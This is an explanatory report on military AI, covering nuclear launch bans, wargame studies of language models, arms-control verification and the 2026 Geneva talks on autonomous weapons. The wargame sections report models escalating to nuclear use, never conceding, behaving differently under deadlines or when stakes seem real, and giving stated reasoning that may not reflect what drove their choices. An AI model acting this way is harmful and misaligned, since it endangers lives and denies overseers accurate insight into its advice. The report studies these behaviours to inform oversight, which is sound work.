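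The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would turn part of the American promise into law by barring AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed such a ban in 2023. According to Liang, the committee did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that would also have banned AI from choosing nuclear targets. The law already makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

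The governments that made these promises gave up little. Singer thinks Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would have considered automating launch anyway, and New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls their statement "low-hanging fruit". The agreement is therefore weak evidence that either government would accept a limit on something it wanted, such as AI that interprets warnings or compares plans of attack.

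### Language models as advisers

Singer estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of nuclear attack and choose a response. Hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors so that the defender detects them late, could cut this to less than 10 minutes. With so little time, a president would depend more heavily on the first assessment and list of options they received.

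Researchers have tested how language models behave in such crises by having them play wargames. In an early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had each of five language models run eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. The models, which are now long out of date, tended to escalate, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some started arms races between the countries, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

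In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played against each other and against copies of themselves as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose what to actually do. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

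At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or went further, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

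GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with one, it used them every time and won 75 percent. No scenario was run both with and without a deadline, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. Still, a buyer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it far more cautious than it was.

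Payne's figures seem to conflict with those of a larger test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, from CSIS and Scale AI, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios by experts in international relations. They asked each version of each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalating a crisis, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. The rate of choosing either to use or to threaten to use them ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

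Part of the gap exists because Payne's models had more chances to choose a nuclear attack. The games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, 47 percent of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from other differences in design. Payne's models could lose the game and faced an opponent that kept escalating, while Jensen and colleagues asked for only one recommendation.

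Inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression in an AI adviser. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and neither in others. A staff officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. The most consistent model, Gemini, most often advised against any escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

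The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical situations, they chose a nuclear threat or attack an average of 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because the difference could be appropriate given the countries' different nuclear doctrines.

### What a simulated crisis can show

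Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so their results cannot show whether models are more dangerous than human advisers. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare the two, using a simulated crisis between the United States and China played by teams of national-security experts and simulated teams of language models. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and were sensitive to details of the scenario. The game had no nuclear options and the models were from the same generation as those Rivera tested, so it provides little evidence about the nuclear advice current models would give.

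*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that these games are evidence about language models, not about how human leaders would behave. Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate partly because of their training data. Famous books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the training data. If this is right, better training data might make models more cautious, though nobody has yet shown that it would.

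A game can show that a model is unstable, that a deadline changes its behaviour or that it never offers a concession. These are good reasons to reject it as an adviser. A good result is weaker evidence in the model's favour, because the next crisis will differ from the game and the model may behave differently when the stakes appear real. The games also do not measure what a president would do with the advice. A leader might ignore a recommendation to attack, or might find it easier to order an attack that a respected system had recommended. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the second possibility is worth testing with real officials under time pressure.

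### Checking a model's advice in a real crisis

A military that trained an AI adviser on thousands of simulated crises might get worse advice in a real one, because the model could mistake it for another simulation with no lives at stake. Officers might not notice the mistake, since the advice could look the same as it did in training. The opposite error caused a false alarm in 1979, when a warning system presented an exercise as a real attack.

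People can check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but that text may not reveal what produced the answer. Payne designed his game partly to examine whether the models' stated reasons influenced their choices.

His explanations of why the models escalated rely on about 780,000 words that the models produced about their own reasoning, so they are weaker if the stated reasons did not influence the choices. An officer who asked a model to justify a recommendation would also have to judge whether its stated reasons were the real ones, and would have only minutes to do so.

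The danger also depends on what a model is given the power to do. A model that only writes assessments can do harm only through the people who act on them, but one that can send orders or change what a commander sees on screen could do harm before anyone reads its reasoning. Governments that have promised to keep the launch decision human have mostly not said which of these powers they would give to AI in the steps before that decision.

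## Whether rivals can agree to hold back

Governments gave up little when they promised to keep people in charge of launching nuclear weapons. An agreement on drones and other conventional weapons would require them to give up more, because some armed forces already use the weapons it would restrict.

### What an agreement would have to achieve

Suppose two rival states decide every month whether to keep human approval for drone strikes. If only one drops it, that state gains 3 invented units a month from faster and larger attacks, and its rival loses 4. If both drop it, these effects cancel out. In either case, a state that drops approval also loses 2 a month to accidents.

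Each state then does better without approval, whatever the other does. If its rival keeps approval, a state gains 1 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. If its rival has dropped approval, the state loses 2 by dropping it too and 4 by keeping it. Both therefore drop it and lose 2 a month, although both would have preferred that both kept it. An agreement could prevent that loss if each could catch the other cheating.

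Rivals would also have to catch cheating quickly. Suppose the rivalry lasts 24 months, and a state that discovers cheating drops human approval too. The cheat gains 1 point for each month before discovery and loses 2 for each month afterwards, so it comes out ahead if the cheating stays hidden for more than 16 months. If better software halved the harm from accidents, the cheating would only have to stay hidden for more than 8 months. More reliable weapons would therefore do less harm but make an agreement harder to keep.

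States don't need an agreement when the weapons are very dangerous. If losses from accidents exceed 4 a month, neither state would drop approval even if its rival did. If losses are between 3 and 4, each state would keep approval as long as it expected the other to, so reassurance might be enough.

### What inspectors could check

Arms control has usually relied on things inspectors can measure. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that AI has no equivalent test. Some researchers study how neural networks reach their answers, but experts don't yet agree on what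 the results prove.

A drone with terminal guidance already has a camera, a computer and software that recognises targets. A single setting may determine whether it waits for a pilot to choose one. Even if inspectors checked the software, the army could update it after they left. By contrast, a factory that makes five missiles a month needs 20 months to build 100, which gives rivals time to detect the buildup through satellite images or inspections. Few armies would let an enemy inspect their targeting software anyway, since the enemy could study it for weaknesses.

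Limits on hardware are easier to check. States could cap the range or explosive charge of small drones, or require every attack drone to carry a radio link to an operator. Wreckage would provide some evidence. Ukrainian technicians, for example, found no parts in the V2U that would let an operator control it. But a radio in the wreckage wouldn't show that anyone had used it. The radio rule would also need an exception for drones piloted through a fibre-optic cable.

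A limit on behaviour, such as a ban on strikes on people without human approval, addresses the actual concern and would still apply if the hardware changed, but it is much harder to check. A strike looks the same from the ground whether a pilot or a program picked the target. Even a hit in a heavily jammed area proves little, because the pilot may have locked on before jamming cut the link. An army could keep tamper-proof records of each approval and open them to investigators, but it is unlikely to do so during a war. The records would also not show whether the officer had checked the target or just clicked a button.

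In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggest restricting physical features or behaviour that outsiders can observe. For example, two navies could agree to keep uncrewed boats at least 2 km from crewed warships. Radar could show whether both sides obeyed. The rule would not reveal who controlled a boat, but it would reduce the damage a faulty one could do.

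### Why some limits lasted

Scharre and Lamberth looked at past attempts to restrict weapons and concluded that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that narrower limits might work. States are more willing to give up a weapon if it seems horrible and has little military value. Success also depends on how clear the limit is, how many states have to take part, and whether they can comply and can tell if others are complying, which does not always require formal inspections.

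The rules on submarines were clear but failed. A protocol signed in London in 1936 barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship until its crew and passengers were safe, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. A submarine had no room for the merchant ship's crew, and to stop the ship it had to surface, where even a small gun could sink it.

Germany accepted the protocol, and Hitler at first ordered his navy to obey it. On 3 September 1939, hours after Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. Its commander apparently mistook the liner for an armed ship. Britain armed its merchant ships and had them report submarines by radio, and Germany gradually relaxed its rules. In August 1940 it announced that it would sink ships on sight around Britain. The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over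 such attacks, but it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The protocol failed because it took away most of the submarine's military value. Requiring a person to approve every strike at the last moment would do the same to a drone in a jammed area. It would interfere much less with a planned attack on a building, where there is usually time to check. A limit that covered only such attacks would therefore be more likely to survive a war, though it would leave out the drones that currently create the most pressure to hand decisions to AI.

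Restraint over poison gas lasted longer in the same war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using gas but not possessing it, and many states reserved the right to retaliate. Germany and Britain both had large stocks, and Germany also had nerve agents that the Allies lacked. Germany murdered prisoners with gas in its camps, but neither side used it on a large scale on European battlefields. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas, which suggests that fear of retaliation did more than the protocol to restrain armies in Europe.

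Fear of retaliation explains only part of the difference between gas and submarine warfare, because both sides could also attack each other's shipping. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributes much of the difference to military culture. The German navy saw attacks on trade as the purpose of its submarines, while the armies on both sides regarded gas as a nuisance that did not fit how they wanted to fight. If he is right, commanders' attitudes to autonomous weapons may matter as much as the wording of a treaty. In that case, an Autonomous Warfare Command would make restraint harder by giving some officers a career built on these weapons.

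A ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has lasted since 1995, though armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and damage sensors. When states agreed to the ban, a Chinese company had already offered a blinding laser for sale, but no army depended on one. The ban has no inspection system, and whether a laser is legal depends on what its designers intended, which is about as hard to check as a drone's software.

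This is the most encouraging of the three cases for people who want limits on autonomous weapons, because the limit has lasted without inspections. But it is the least similar to autonomous weapons, since few armies had much use for blinding lasers, while autonomous drones are already valuable. The line between permitted and forbidden use is also hard to draw for autonomous weapons. For example, in 2018 China proposed a definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons that included only those nobody could switch off, so almost any army could stay outside the definition by adding an off switch.

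### How the talks in Geneva ended

The blinding-laser ban is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the same convention for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. The group's Dutch chair revised a draft from meeting to meeting. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal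 autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Campaigners complained that the United States and Russia had weakened it.

The convention's review conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November, was due to decide what would follow the experts' mandate. According to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), the chair proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol. The United States wanted five years of talks on a non-binding agreement, and argued that existing law governs how armies use weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which oversees the Geneva Conventions, thinks existing law does not adequately address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. It wanted binding rules within a year.

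Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, so delegates continued informally. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority supported the chair's proposal early in the week. By Friday night the supporters had replaced a protocol with an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

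Under the final decision, states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the experts will report back in 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) notes that the resulting rules could be binding or optional. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the outcome as a commitment to develop rules by 2028. That is accurate but sounds firmer than the decision is, since any member can still block the result. Negotiators told NPR that the outcome was better than nothing. In its statement, the Red Cross committee regrets the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (ICRC, 2026).

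Løvold, whose newsletter supports a treaty, blames Russia and the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites two European Union diplomats who told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding rules.

The United States and Russia blocked the same text, but that does not show that either acted out of fear of its rivals. The United States based its case on existing law, and the Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations. A state might refuse a treaty because it expects to fall behind in autonomous weapons and doesn't trust its rivals to obey, or because it expects to lead, even if it does trust them. The public positions don't distinguish between these motives.

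### Who supports limits elsewhere

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus, and most of its members keep voting for limits, but its resolutions are not binding. On 1 December 2025 it adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which called on the Geneva group to complete its draft with a view to negotiations. The vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, including China's. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as opponents.

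Support for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons has been stable. Stop Killer Robots reports that in the committee that votes before the full General Assembly, 161 states voted in favor in 2024 (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*) and 156 in 2025 (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Its figure for 2026 is 163 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). More importantly, the United States went from supporting such a resolution in 2024 to opposing one in 2025. The United States, China and Russia account for about half of the world's military spending, so a large majority without them does little to relieve the pressure they put on each other.

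The assembly also voted 167 to 5 to hold informal discussions on military AI more generally. It voted 118 to 9 to demand human control of nuclear command systems. Russia voted against this, and so did the United States, Britain and France, although those three had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions on nuclear use.

Some governments have tried less formal agreements. At a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding list of 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China refused to sign. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a similar document at the previous summit, in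 Seoul in 2024.

At the summit, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. This is unusually direct evidence that officials feel competitive pressure. Ukraine signed while it was using AI-guided drones against Russia every day. The principles evidently required little of it, so signing them is weak evidence that a state would give up a useful weapon.

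States that want binding rules could write a treaty without the countries that object, as many did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel landmines without the United States, Russia or China. Most members kept to that ban for decades. But in 2025, after three years of full-scale war in Ukraine, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to withdraw because they feared Russia, which had never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia might also hold in peacetime and then lose the members that feel most threatened.

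### Hotlines, tests and limits on automatic fire

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, because countries are still working out what they want from the technology. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits on weapons. These measures require less trust than a treaty, and states can adopt them without defining an autonomous weapon.

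The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent collisions and simulated attacks between their ships and aircraft at sea, and their naval officers met every year to discuss incidents. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles. A navy would need to know, for example, how a rival's uncrewed boat would react if a warship crossed its path. The rival might describe the boat's general behaviour to avoid losing it in an accident, without revealing how it chooses targets.

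A hotline would help only if both governments were willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A hotline would also be too slow to stop a flash war. If two fleets' software exchanged fire every five seconds and officials needed five minutes to reach each other, the fleets would exchange fire 60 times before anyone spoke. The call could still help both sides establish what had happened and prevent the next attack.

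Restraint in using poison gas survived an accident partly because people had time to investigate. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship at Bari, in Italy, that was secretly carrying mustard gas. Hundreds of people were injured, and some doctors at first suspected a German gas attack. An American medical officer traced the gas to the Allied ship, and the Allies did not retaliate. Software that retaliated within seconds would have left no time to investigate.

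Navies could preserve some of this time by letting their software shoot down incoming missiles and drones but requiring an officer's approval to attack the ship that launched them. In the example of the two fleets, one would still mistakenly shoot down a drone, but the other's software would not fire back at the ship, so the officer would have the minute needed to understand the situation. If the attack was real, the fleet would have to rely on its interceptors for that minute, while a rival firing every five seconds could launch 12 salvos.

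A rule that separates missiles from ships is easier to program than the orders commanders give people. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that an officer can interpret an ambiguous instruction to use force in self-defence without starting a war, but he doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way. Such a rule would probably work less well on land, where the same drone can scout, relay signals or attack.

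States could also agree on shared standards for testing whether software recognises ambulances, surrendering soldiers or decoys, and publish the methods while keeping their results secret. Each would gain better tests even if its rival ignored the standards. But a rival couldn't tell from a published method whether a weapon had passed, so standards would make weapons safer without doing much to reassure rivals. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military AI that calls for rigorous testing, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

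### Whether a state can hold back alone

If unreliable weapons mainly harmed their owners, states might not need an agreement. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle may hit a friendly one, and commanders who cannot predict what a weapon will do have good reason not to use it. The American army kept its armed robots behind sandbags for this reason, though no treaty required it. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that in most military revolutions, finding the best way to use a technology mattered more than getting it first. A state that tested carefully while its rival rushed might therefore end up with the better force.

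This argument is strong near the front line. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target in 5 of every 100 flights. Where half of the vehicles nearby are friendly, two or three of those five mistakes might hit the drone's own side, and the brigade would soon stop using it. If the same drone flies 200 km behind enemy lines, all five mistakes will hit civilians, empty trucks or decoys, and its owner may never find out. In the two-state model, only harm that a government counts as its own makes dropping approval less appealing.

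Careful testing also takes time, which a state under attack may not have. Ukraine could not have waited for fully reliable guidance while it was losing most of its drones to jamming. A state that holds back alone may eventually face a rival that has corrected its early mistakes through use. Even Scharre, who values human judgement, expects strong competitive pressure to remove people from at least some decisions.

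Holding back alone works better against a flash war, because a rapid exchange needs two sides that retaliate automatically. If only one fleet required an officer to approve attacks on ships, the other could fire on it by mistake, but no automatic reply would set off the next round. The careful fleet would risk up to a minute of unanswered fire, though its officer would still decide whether to escalate, even without an agreement with the rival.
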